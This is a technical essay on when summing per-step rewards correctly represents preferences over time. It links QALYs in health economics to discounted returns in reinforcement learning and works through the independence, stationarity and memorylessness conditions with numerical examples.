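# When Summing Per-Step Rewards Is a Valid Model of What People Value over Time

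## How value over time is added up in health economics and reinforcement learning

Many decisions have consequences that stretch over years. Comparing the options requires valuing each *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions over time. Health economics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take) both do this by dividing time into steps, giving each step a number, and adding up the numbers. Health economists call the total quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, and use it to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. Reinforcement learning researchers call the total the *return* and train software agents to maximize it.

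Adding up value over time is useful only to the extent that it matches what people prefer. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman (2015) describes two lives that cast doubt on this match. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, improves through middle age and ends in a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and declines into a miserable old age. Suppose we score four twenty-year stretches of the improving life 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those of the declining life 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both lives total 10, so anyone who values a life by the plain sum must judge them equally good.

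Velleman guesses, without survey evidence, that most people would call the improving life better, and does not insist that this preference is correct. The preference only has to be reasonable for the argument to work, because a plain sum rules it out.

### The QALY formula

The QALY scale assigns 1 to full health and 0 to being dead. Most other states fall in between, but states that people consider worse than death get negative values. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the term dates from the early 1970s, researchers first proposed QALYs as an outcome for cost-effectiveness analysis in 1977, and their use grew in the 1990s.

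If a person stays in one state of health until death, the formula is a single multiplication:

QALYs = Q × T

Here Q is the value of the state and T is the number of years spent in it. Ten years in a state valued at 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. The gain from a treatment is the QALYs with it minus the QALYs without it.

Health usually changes, and nobody knows in advance how. Tsuchiya and Dolan (2005), in *The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles*, give a version that covers both complications. In slightly simplified notation:

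expected QALYs = sum over all periods t and health states h of p(h, t) × Q(h) / (1 + r)^t

Here p(h, t) is the probability of being in state h in period t, and r is the discount rate, which gives later periods less weight.

Suppose a patient would live two more years at a quality weight of 0.5 without treatment, or one hard year at 0.4 and then three years at 0.8 with it. With no discounting, treatment gives 0.4 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.8 QALYs against 1.0 without it, a gain of 1.8. Discounting at 3% a year, starting from the second year, reduces the totals to 2.66 and 0.99 and the gain to about 1.68. If the treatment also carries a 10% risk of immediate death, its expected value falls to 0.9 × 2.66 = 2.40 QALYs and the gain to 1.41.

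If the treated patient had the three good years first and the hard year last, the undiscounted total would still be 2.8, but the discounted total would rise from 2.66 to 2.70 because the good years would come sooner. Ordinary discounting therefore ranks the declining sequence above the improving one, which is the opposite of what Velleman expects most people to say.

### The return in a Markov decision process

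Reinforcement learning usually starts from a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state s and chooses an action a. It receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

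where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the average return it would produce, weighted by the probability of each trajectory. Because the reward depends on the current step and not on what came before, researchers call it a *Markov reward*.

This is the QALY formula in other letters:

| QALY model | Markov decision process |
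|---|---|
| State of health in year t | State at step t |
| Quality weight Q(h) times the length of the period | Reward for the step |
| 1 / (1 + r) | Discount factor γ |
| Being dead, valued at 0 | A final state that the agent never leaves and that pays 0 |
| Choice of treatment | Policy |
| Expected QALYs under a treatment | Value of the policy |

The table leaves out the action. A Markov reward can depend on the agent's action as well as the state, while the quality weight in the QALY formula depends only on the state. In practice, modellers get around this easily. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Marrero, 2026) models the treatment of high blood pressure in yearly steps, with 21 possible intensities of medication. The reward is the quality weight of the patient's condition minus a small penalty for the burden of taking drugs (0.002 for a full dose, 0.001 for a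 half dose). With a discount factor of 0.97, the return is the patient's discounted QALYs.

Karampelesis, Denazis and colleagues (2026) do much the same for the dosing of breast cancer drugs in older patients, using 500 simulated patients, in *From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence*. Each step lasts three months, so a step in full health would be worth 0.25 QALYs. The rewards they estimate range from 0.046 to 0.122, and their discount factor of about 0.992 per step is again equivalent to a discount rate of roughly 3% a year.

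The two fields do not always discount for the same reason. Murphy points out that a γ below 1 keeps the return finite when a process could go on forever. It also works like a constant probability of 1 − γ that the process stops at the next step. That interpretation fits health models badly because their transition probabilities already include the patient's chance of dying. Chen and Marrero instead justify their discount as a preference for getting health benefits sooner.

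### Expected utility, and where the numbers come from

Both formulas deal with chance by averaging, which is justified by *expected utility theory*. In this theory, a person assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet four consistency conditions. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so health economists can set death at 0 and full health at 1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning by treating an agent's entire history, or trajectory, as the outcome.

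The theorem does not imply that the utility of a trajectory is a sum. Suppose someone's utility for T years in full health is the square root of T. This person would be equally happy with 5 years for certain or a coin flip between 0 and 20 years, since half of √20 equals √5. That preference is quite cautious but consistent with expected utility. Under a plain count of QALYs, the coin flip would be worth 10 years.

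There are three standard ways of getting a quality weight out of a person:

- In the *standard gamble*, the person chooses between living in the imperfect state for certain and a gamble with probability p of perfect health and 1 − p of death. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of patients' treatment preferences, the interviewers varied p until the patient could not choose between the two. That p is the utility of the state. It follows directly from expected utility, because the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.
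- In the *time trade-off*, the person chooses between ten years in the state and a shorter time t in full health, with death following in both cases. The researchers behind *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a severe skin disease, varied t until people were indifferent and took t / 10 as the weight.
- On a *rating scale*, the person marks a point on a line between, for example, the worst imaginable health and perfect health. This is the easiest method to understand, but many researchers do not accept the scores as true utilities, because the person never risks or gives up anything.

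Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999 and found that 40% of the measurements used time trade-off, 31% used rating scales and 29% used the standard gamble. Because gambles and trade-offs take a lot of interview time, researchers also use questionnaires such as the EQ-5D. These convert a patient's answers about pain, mobility and so on into a weight, using valuations that members of the public gave earlier.

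The time trade-off assumes more than the standard gamble does. Dividing t by 10 is valid only if ten years at Q are worth the same as 10 × Q years in full health, which is the QALY formula itself. Suppose the cautious person from above has a utility of 0.7 × √T for T years in some state. A standard gamble over ten years gives a weight of 0.7. In a time trade-off, the same person is indifferent when √t = 0.7 × √10, so t is 4.9 years and the weight is 0.49. The two weights differ even though the person's preferences are consistent. Studies also find a persistent gap between the two methods, and Turner and colleagues mention attitudes to risk over length of life as one proposed explanation.

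In reinforcement learning, the designer traditionally writes the reward function by hand. Developers can also fit one to people's choices between trajectories.

### Why both fields add

The main reason for summing is practical. Tsuchiya and Dolan note that health states can combine over time in infinitely many ways, and that valuing each combination would be "quite impractical". Even a coarse model with ten conditions, like Chen and Marrero's, would give 10³⁰ sequences over thirty years if patients could move freely between conditions. The real number is smaller because death is permanent. If value is a sum, ten quality weights and a discount rate are enough to value every sequence.

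A sum also makes it possible to plan one step at a time. The return from any step onward is that step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step onward. The best achievable value V of a state therefore satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state]

A planner can start at the last step, where the best action is easy to find, and work backwards. This is valid because the reward an agent collected before reaching a state adds the same amount to the total for every option it now has, so it doesn't affect which option is best. If the value of next year depended on what last year was like, the agent would need to know more than its current state to choose the best action.

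The breast cancer model has eight states, two doses and 40 visits per simulated patient. Working backwards from the last visit takes 8 × 2 × 40 = 640 evaluations, whereas checking every rule that assigns a dose to each state at each visit would mean comparing 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, rules.

### Three claims inside one formula

People who write down a discounted sum of rewards usually commit themselves to three things at once:

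1. *Additivity*: the value of a trajectory is v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …, where x₁ is what happens in period 1, and each term depends on its own period only.
2. *A common reward function*: each of those terms is the same function v, multiplied by some weight for the period.
3. *Constant discounting*: the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on.

Preferences can be additive over time even if no single reward function fits every age. Someone may mind infertility a great deal at 30 and not at all at 80, while minding pain equally at both ages. No set of weights on the two ages can express this, because a weight scales infertility and pain together. The usual fix is to include age in the state. Chen and Marrero do this so that disease risks can change as patients get older.

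Constant discounting can also fail without the other two failing. Suppose someone gives the present year a weight of 1 and every later year a weight of 0.7. Today this person would agree to lose 0.8 next year in order to gain 1 the year after, since 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) is positive. A year later, if the weights start again from the new present, the loss counts as 0.8 and the gain as only 0.7, so the person backs out. Under constant discounting, the passage of time alone never causes such a reversal.

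So a preference for the improving life is not by itself evidence against additivity. If each twenty-year stretch counts 10% more than the one before, the improving life scores 12.2 and the declining one 11.1, which are still sums, with a negative discount rate. Another of Velleman's examples is harder to explain with a weighted sum. A politician struggles for years and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires, with the same well-being at every moment in both versions. Velleman thinks the first life is better, because the victory makes the struggle worthwhile, while the lottery win makes it pointless. Weighting the years differently cannot give the first life a higher score, because well-being is the same in every year of both lives.

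One reply is to include a person's history in the value assigned to each moment. In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown discusses such a proposal by the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who argues that winning a sports trophy is a better moment for someone who trained for years than for someone who wins it by a fluke. Brown has two objections. Later events would sometimes have to change how well off a person was years earlier, which seems implausible. The improving and declining lives would also no longer have equal totals, as the original example assumed.

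Bowling and colleagues describe a version that escapes the first objection, in which the reward for each step is the change in the utility of the whole history when that step is added. These rewards sum to the right total, and the later event gets all the credit for redeeming the earlier one. But this works for any preferences that have a utility function, so a sum of this kind is not evidence of what people value. This definition also requires the agent to remember the whole history. Additivity restricts preferences only when each term depends on its own period alone, and a Markov reward needs a condition on preferences beyond the four conditions behind expected utility.

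With that further condition, Bowling and colleagues prove that a single reward function works at every step, but they let the discount factor γ depend on what has just happened. This does not guarantee additivity, because the contribution of a later step can depend on the earlier one. If γ is 0.9 after one event and 0.5 after another, a reward of 1 at the next step adds 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

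## The conditions under which preferences can be written as a sum

Decision theorists judge whether a sum can describe someone's preferences by what the person ignores when choosing. The more the person ignores, the simpler the formula. The table lists four conditions, and each row adds one condition to those in the rows above.

| Condition | What does not affect the choice | Utility of a trajectory |
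|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence | Periods that are identical in two certain trajectories | An increasing function of a sum (with three or more periods) |
| Utility independence | Periods that are identical in every outcome of two gambles | A sum or a product |
| Additive independence | How states in different periods go together | v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + … |
| Stationarity | A shared first period, and the date at which the rest begins | v(x₁) + γv(x₂) + γ²v(x₃) + … |

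### Preferential independence ranks certain trajectories

*Preferential independence* holds if the choice between two deterministic trajectories never depends on what happens in the periods where they are identical. Suppose two treatments lead to different health before age 70 but the same health afterwards. A patient whose preferences meet this condition can choose between them without knowing what their health will be after 70.

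If at least three periods matter, and small changes in a trajectory never cause jumps in how good it is, this condition guarantees that there are functions v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, one for each period, such that the person always prefers the trajectory with the higher sum. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) credits results of this kind to Debreu, Fishburn, and Keeney and Raiffa. With only two periods, the condition is so weak that anyone who always prefers better health to worse in each period meets it, however strangely they combine the two.

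This sum only has to rank guaranteed trajectories correctly. Any increasing function of it ranks them the same way, but these functions can rank gambles differently. The cautious person whose utility for T years in full health is √T ranks guaranteed lives by their length, as a count of QALYs does, yet finds a coin flip between 0 and 20 years only as good as 5 guaranteed years. So a sum can predict every choice between guaranteed trajectories and still lead to bad advice when outcomes are uncertain, as they nearly always are in medicine.

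### Utility independence leaves a sum or a product

*Utility independence* extends the condition to gambles. If some periods are identical in every possible outcome of two gambles, what happens in those periods must not affect which gamble the person chooses.

The cautious person fails this test. Suppose their utility is the square root of total QALYs, and both options start with the same 16 years. The person then gets either 5 years in full health for certain or a coin flip between 0 and 20 such years. If the first 16 years are spent in a state that adds 0 QALYs, the two options are equally good, as before. If those years are spent in full health, the certain option has a utility of √21, or about 4.58, and the coin flip has an expected utility of (√16 + √36) / 2 = 5. The person now prefers the coin flip, although the first 16 years are the same under both options.

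Bleichrodt and Filko (2008), in *New tests of QALYs when health varies over time*, give a less mathematical reason why someone might fail it. Consider two coin flips over three periods of life:

- Option 1: good, good, poor on heads, and poor, fair, poor on tails.
- Option 2: fair, good, poor on heads, and fair, fair, poor on tails.

Suppose a person is indifferent between options 1 and 2, and the last period then changes from poor to good health in all four outcomes. Utility independence requires the person to stay indifferent. But option 2 no longer involves any poor health, while option 1 still does on tails, so the person could easily come to prefer option 2.

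For those who do meet the condition, the possible formulas are few. Fix the first of two periods at some state x. The person's choices between gambles over the second period are the same whatever x is. Since preferences over gambles determine utilities except for the zero and the unit, changing x can only shift the utilities of the second period or rescale them:

U(x, y) = g(x) + f(x) × V(y), with f(x) positive

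Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2011), in *Utility independence of multiattribute utility theory is equivalent to standard sequence invariance*, prove a general version of this. If the first period is also utility independent of the second, the formula has to work in both directions, and with suitable zeros and units it becomes

U(x, y) = u₁(x) + u₂(y) + k × u₁(x) × u₂(y)

The total utility of two periods, U = u₁ + u₂ + ku₁u₂, is a simple sum if k is 0. Otherwise, it can be rewritten as a product, 1 + kU = (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂). If k is positive, a good period is worth more when the other period is good too. If k is negative, a good period partly makes up for a bad one.

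Bleichrodt and Filko cite a theorem by Miyamoto and Wakker that extends this to more periods for states better than death. If utility independence holds but additive independence does not, utility is a product of one term per period. Experimental support for utility independence is therefore not enough to support a sum. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory without Expected Utility Foundations*, Miyamoto and Wakker (1996) also show that results of this type still hold under the main ways in which people depart from expected utility.

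The same argument supports the multiplication in the QALY formula. Let x be a constant state of health and y the number of years spent in it. Zero years are worth the same in every state, so g(x) must be constant, and we can set it to 0. Utility is then f(x) × V(y), quality times some function of duration. So far, V does not have to be proportional to time, and for the cautious person it is a square root.

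When people are asked directly whether they meet utility independence, they may ignore whatever the options have in common to make the question easier. Bleichrodt and colleagues offer an indirect test. The researcher finds a series of durations that are equally far apart in utility when the person lives in one state of health, then builds a second series for another state, starting from the same first two durations. If preferential independence holds, utility independence holds if and only if the two series always match. Each gamble in these questions can lead to one state of health if an event happens and to another if it does not, so no single state is common to every outcome and there is less to ignore.

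### Additive independence and the cross-difference

*Additive independence* rules out the product form by requiring that preferences depend only on the probability of each state in each period, not on which states occur together across periods. Economists also call it marginality, because the probability of a state in a single period is a marginal probability.

Suppose life has two periods, and each is either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0.551. Bleichrodt and Filko use 0.551 as the value of a state with some problems in self-care, daily activities, pain and mood. Compare two coin flips. The first leads to two good periods or two bad ones. The second leads to one of each, and the coin decides the order. Both give a 50% chance of good health in each period, so additive independence requires indifference between the two flips.

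| How the person values a life | Good twice or bad twice | One of each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two periods | ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.102 = 1.551 | 1.551 |
| Product of the two periods | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.304 = 0.652 | 0.551 |

The *cross-difference* measures the departure from a sum. If a or b comes first and c or d comes second, it is

U(a, c) + U(b, d) − U(a, d) − U(b, c)

When a and c are good and b and d are bad, the cross-difference is 0 for the sum. For the product it is 1 + 0.304 − 0.551 − 0.551 = 0.202, twice the gap between the two coin flips. The person would rather gamble on getting both good periods or neither if the cross-difference is positive, and would rather be sure of getting one if it is negative.

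A cross-difference of zero everywhere is exactly what a sum needs. Keep b and d fixed as reference states and rearrange:

U(a, c) = U(a, d) + [U(b, c) − U(b, d)]

The first term on the right depends only on a and the bracket only on c, so utility is a sum over the two periods. With more periods, the same step works for one pair at a time.

Only choices between gambles could reveal the 0.202. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so someone who multiplies ranks lives whose outcomes are certain exactly as someone who adds logarithms does.

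Choices between gambles can be misleading because people do not always treat a 50% chance as 50%. Suppose someone values lives by a sum but gives the better outcome of a coin flip a weight of only 0.4. Then "good twice or bad twice" is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.102 = 1.461, which is less than 1.551. The person turns it down and seems to have a negative cross-difference, although the true one is zero.

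Bleichrodt and Quiggin's condition of *generalized marginality* avoids this. Bleichrodt and Filko explain it with two gambles that differ in only one period. In another period, both gambles give state v on heads and state w on tails. A person who is indifferent between the gambles must stay indifferent when any other pair of states replaces v and w in both. If the person values profiles by a sum, v and w add the same amount to the value of each gamble, whatever weight the person puts on heads, so replacing them doesn't affect the comparison. Bleichrodt and Quiggin also proved the converse, that given a rich enough set of health states, anyone who meets the condition values profiles by a sum.

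The condition is demanding. If the second period in options 1 and 2 changes from good on heads and fair on tails to poor on heads and very poor on tails, a person who was indifferent between the options must remain indifferent. But only option 1 now offers a chance of any time in good health, and Bleichrodt and Filko think that someone might well choose it for that reason. They see no reason in advance why people would, or should, obey the condition.

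### Stationarity gives one reward function and one discount factor

Additive independence still allows a different function for each period. *Stationarity*, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1960, limits how these functions can differ. It requires that if two trajectories are identical in the first period, removing that period and moving the rest one period earlier doesn't change which trajectory is better.

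If this condition also holds for gambles, then v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + … and v₁(x₂) + v₂(x₃) + … rank the options in the same way, so they can differ only in their zero and unit. Apart from constants that do not affect any choice, v₂ is therefore γ times v₁, v₃ is γ times v₂, and so on with the same γ, which gives the discounted sum v₁(x₁) + γv₁(x₂) + γ²v₁(x₃) + …. γ is below 1 only if the person also prefers to have good things sooner.

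Someone who minds infertility at 30 but not at 80 violates stationarity, and so does someone who weights this year at 1 and every later year at 0.7. Both people's preferences can still satisfy additive independence.

### Memoryless preferences in reinforcement learning

The classical theorems assume that any state in one period can be combined with any state in the next. Hypothetical health profiles meet this assumption, but trajectories in a Markov decision process generally don't, because each step has to start where the previous one ended. A robot that ends one step in the kitchen cannot begin the next one in the garage. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore use conditions on how trajectories begin and how they continue.

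Their *memorylessness* condition is that the choice between two gambles over the future does not depend on how the agent reached its current state. Together with the four conditions of expected utility, this gives each step t a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t). If τ is what follows, then

u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)

The reasoning is the same as for utility independence. Putting t in front of every option leaves their ranking unchanged, so it can only shift their utilities by r(t) and rescale them by m(t).

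The product of health states fits this formula. If the utility of a life is the product minus 1, full health throughout has utility 0, and a year at quality q has a reward of q − 1 and a multiplier of q. Two bad periods at q = 0.551 then have utility −0.449 + 0.551 × (−0.449) = −0.696, which equals their product, 0.304, minus 1.

Planning one step at a time still works with multipliers. They scale the value of every possible future by the same positive number, so the past still cannot change which future is best. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, as long as the long-run values exist, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The convenience of Bellman's equation is therefore a good reason to want memoryless preferences, but it does not justify insisting on a plain sum.

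With multipliers, what happens later can change which earlier step was best. Suppose step A has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.1, step B has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and both lead to the same state, from which two continuations are available, worth 10 and 9. Taken alone, A is better than B. But A followed by the better continuation is worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while B followed by the worse one is worth 0 + 1 × 9 = 9. Choosing the better step and the better continuation therefore gives a lower total than choosing the worse of each, which can't happen when rewards are simply summed.

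To remove the multiplier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh strengthen memorylessness to *additivity*. Suppose two gambles each have a branch with the same probability and the same beginning. Replacing that beginning with the same new one in both gambles must not change which gamble is preferred, even if their other branches differ.

The proof takes a few lines. A coin flip between τ and nothing is obviously as good as a coin flip between nothing and τ. Now put t in front of whatever comes up on heads. By additivity, the two coin flips must still be equally good:

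½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] + ½ × 0 = ½r(t) + ½u(τ)

This is true only if m(t) is 1, unless τ is worth 0. The reward for the step is then all that t contributes.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also give an alternative to additivity, which is memorylessness plus a zero cross-difference between beginnings and continuations. The cross-difference requirement, which they credit to Meyer's 1976 work on preferences over time, is the same coin-flip test as in the health example.

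An even stronger condition, path-obliviousness, requires preferences to depend only on where a trajectory starts and ends. Utility is then the value of the end state minus the value of the starting state. This suits chess or freestyle swimming, but not gymnastics, where the whole routine counts.

### Temporal γ-indifference

The condition that Bowling and colleagues add to expected utility is *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any two gambles A and B over histories, and any step t with a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The person must be indifferent between these two options:

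- t followed by A with probability 1 / (1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B alone
- t followed by B with probability 1 / (1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A alone

Putting t in front of A and B multiplies the difference between their values by γ(t). If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and γ(t) is 0.5, the difference falls from 6 to 3.

To see how a Markov reward follows, let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. Equating the expected utilities of the two options and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

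u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

Conversely, suppose this formula holds. Then u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A, so u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t, then B) − γ(t)u(B). Rearranging this equality gives the indifference. Bowling and colleagues also prove that, without the upper limit of 1 on γ(t), their condition is equivalent to memorylessness.

The proof also suggests how to measure the discount factor γ(t). Experiencing t once is worth r(t), and experiencing it twice in a row is worth r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so dividing the second value by the first gives 1 + γ(t) whenever r(t) is not 0. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm for building a reward function relies on these one-step and two-step histories.

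When γ(t) is 1, the two options become even chances, and the condition is

u(t, then A) + u(B) − u(t, then B) − u(A) = 0

This is a cross-difference, with "t" and "nothing" as the two beginnings and A and B as the two continuations. If we write the same equation for another step t′ and subtract, we find that the cross-difference between t and t′ is also zero. So at γ = 1 the condition imposes the same requirement as additive independence, which is that it must not matter which beginning goes with which continuation.

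For other values of γ, the formula gives the cross-difference for any two first steps a and b and any two continuations c and d. The rewards cancel, leaving

(γ(a) − γ(b)) × (u(c) − u(d))

If γ is 0.9 after one event and 0.5 after another, and the continuations are worth 1 and 0, the cross-difference is 0.4. For the product of health states, with multipliers in place of γ, it is (1 − 0.551) × (1 − 0.551) = 0.202, as before. When every step has the same γ, the cross-difference is zero, so an ordinary discounted sum counts as additive over trajectories of equal length. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity condition is stricter because it also compares beginnings of different lengths, so the multiplier must be exactly 1. They reintroduce discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends after each step.

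Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) emphasize in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five conditions. One of them is completeness, which requires a preference or a genuine indifference between any two outcomes. They question whether this is always reasonable, since people may have no common measure for comparing, say, a walk on the beach with breakfast.

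Bowling and colleagues also need an assumption to get from preferences over histories to preferences over policies. They count one policy as better than another if, from some point in time on, the person always prefers the histories it leads to. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes this as a natural choice but only one of several.

### Discount factors that depend on the state

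Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a variable discount factor from preferences over plans, where a plan is a starting state together with a policy. Pitis adds three conditions to those of expected utility theory. Actions the agent will never get to take must not affect its preferences. Preferences between future plans must be the same just before and just after an action. Events in the very distant future must have almost no effect on preferences. The resulting reward and discount factor both depend on the current state and action.

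Pitis illustrates the need for this with a walker on a cliff who can follow a high, middle or low path forever, with values of 50, 0 and 100 respectively. The walker can also climb down one level at a time, but never back up, and plans that include climbing down have their own values. Suppose we fit a reward function with a fixed discount factor of 0.9 to the values of the best plan from each path and of the plans that delay it by one step. Under the fitted rewards, staying on the high path forever is worth −30 instead of 50, and staying on the middle path is worth −20 instead of 0. The two paths are now in the wrong order, and this happens with every fixed discount factor below 1, even though the original values satisfy all seven of Pitis's conditions.

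In Pitis's framework, the discount factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Meyer and Epstein had derived similar formulas in which the factor could not exceed 1. They assume that every conceivable trajectory has bounded utility, including one that repeats the same step forever. Pitis replies that nobody has to value impossible trajectories. For example, a chess program never has to evaluate a game in which a player keeps repeating the same opening move.

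*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a similar formula but applies the conditions of expected utility only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. This allows for agents that get a bonus for varying their actions.

A fixed discount factor can still describe optimal behavior. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct value to both the optimal policy and any single deviation from it. But that function can rank other policies in the wrong order, as it does with the two inferior paths on the cliff. This matters for any agent that has not found the optimal policy and has to choose among worse ones.

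### Behavior that no Markov reward can single out

A Markov reward can always express a goal that consists of a single policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a reward of 1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other is enough. Difficulties begin when several policies are acceptable.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward makes the four policies that do this ("always up", "always right" and so on) better than all others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal. So if "always up" and "always right" are both optimal, a policy that alternates between up and right is optimal too, even though it changes direction.

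Another of Abel and colleagues' examples has the structure of the cross-difference. In a concrete version, an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer accepts red in one room and blue in the other, but not the same color in both. Under a Markov reward, the value of a policy is a sum of one term per room. The two acceptable policies therefore have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both unacceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues show that such preferences violate temporal γ-indifference, because how good a button is depends on which button the agent presses in the other room.

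To see how often such cases occur, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, there were sets for which no reward function made exactly the acceptable policies optimal. This happened more often when the policies in a set differed more from one another. A computer can check each case efficiently because the requirements on the reward form a linear program. The answer depends on the environment, and the same goal can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments even if no single reward function works in both.

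A reward with several components can express more than a single reward. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that such a reward can single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

### What the reward may depend on

Another solution is to let the reward depend on past events by recording them in the state. If the state includes the agent's previous move, a reward for repeating that move expresses "always go in the same direction". Similarly, if the state includes the color of the last button, the reward can be higher when the agent switches colors.

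With unlimited memory, every utility function becomes a sum. Bowling and colleagues get there by paying the agent the change in utility at each step:

r = u(history after the step) − u(history before it)

When we add these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same construction for rewards learned from data, but it has to assume that no two partial trajectories have the same learned representation.

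In the earlier example, where health states are multiplied, the product starts at 1. A bad first period lowers it to 0.551, a reward of −0.449, and a second bad period lowers it to 0.304, a reward of −0.247. If the first period had been good, a bad second period would have had a reward of −0.449. These rewards add up to the total change in the product, but the reward for a bad period depends on what came before it.

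The useful question is therefore how much of the past the rewards must take into account. For the product, the only number needed is the product so far, P, and a period at quality q gets a reward of P × (q − 1). For Velleman's politician, it might be enough to record whether the years of struggle took place.

In general, Pitis suggests treating two histories as the same state if they end in the same situation and lead to the same preferences over everything the agent could do next. This always works in principle, but the number of such states can be infinite even in a finite environment. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also starts from preferences that depend on the full history and then reduces the history to a state.

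The QALY formula assigns each year a number that depends on the patient's state of health that year, but not on how long the patient has already been in that state or which state came before it.

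## Whether a state is worth the same per year however long it lasts

The easiest way to test whether a year in a given state always counts the same is to ask about lives in which health never changes. The person spends T years in state Q and then dies, so no other state of health can influence the answer. Under the QALY formula, such a life is worth V(Q) × T, which is a sum over time because it adds the quality weight V(Q) once for every year.

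### Conditions for constant health

Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, gave this formula its first foundation. They had in mind patients with heart or kidney disease, whose treatment may depend on how they weigh length of life against health. Their conditions are:

- *Mutual utility independence*: choices between gambles over length of life do not depend on the state of health, and choices between gambles over states of health do not depend on how long the states last.
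- *Constant proportional trade-off*: the share of remaining life that a person would give up for better health is the same however much life remains.
- *Risk neutrality*: in any given state, a gamble over length of life is exactly as good as its average length for certain.

The cautious person from earlier, whose utility for T years is proportional to √T, still satisfies the first two conditions. *The Zero-Condition* (Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, 1998) explains why. Utility independence makes utility the product of a quality term and a duration term, V(Q) × W(T). Constant proportional trade-off then requires that cutting a life to a given fraction of its length always reduces W by the same factor, which is true only of powers of T. Under √T, a quarter of the time is worth half as much, whether the cut is from 4 years to 1 or from 40 to 10. Adding risk neutrality leaves only W(T) = T.

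Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, found a shorter route. If a person is risk neutral in every state, utility is a straight line in T for each state:

U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q) × T

The only other requirement is the *zero-condition*, that zero years are worth the same in every state, which nobody can violate. All the lines then start from the same point. If we set the value at that point to 0, C(Q) is 0 for every state and the QALY formula remains.

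Anyone who is risk neutral in every state also meets the other two conditions, so an experiment that finds a violation of either one is evidence against risk neutrality. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that risk neutrality generally fails in direct tests and that people discount later years. Their proof still works if T stands for discounted years. Someone who is risk neutral over discounted years is risk averse over calendar years, which is what most studies find.

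Miyamoto and colleagues drop the assumption of risk neutrality. They require only that the odds at which a person accepts a gamble over length of life are the same in every state, except states exactly as good as death. Together with the zero-condition, this gives V(Q) × W(T), where W can be any function. This general QALY model still sums over years, weighting year t by W(t) − W(t − 1) and giving each state a single value V(Q).

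### Why discounting breaks constant proportional trade-off

Under constant proportional trade-off, someone who would give up 2 years out of 10 to be rid of back pain would also give up 2 months out of 10. If this holds, the time trade-off produces the same quality weight whatever duration the interviewer picks.

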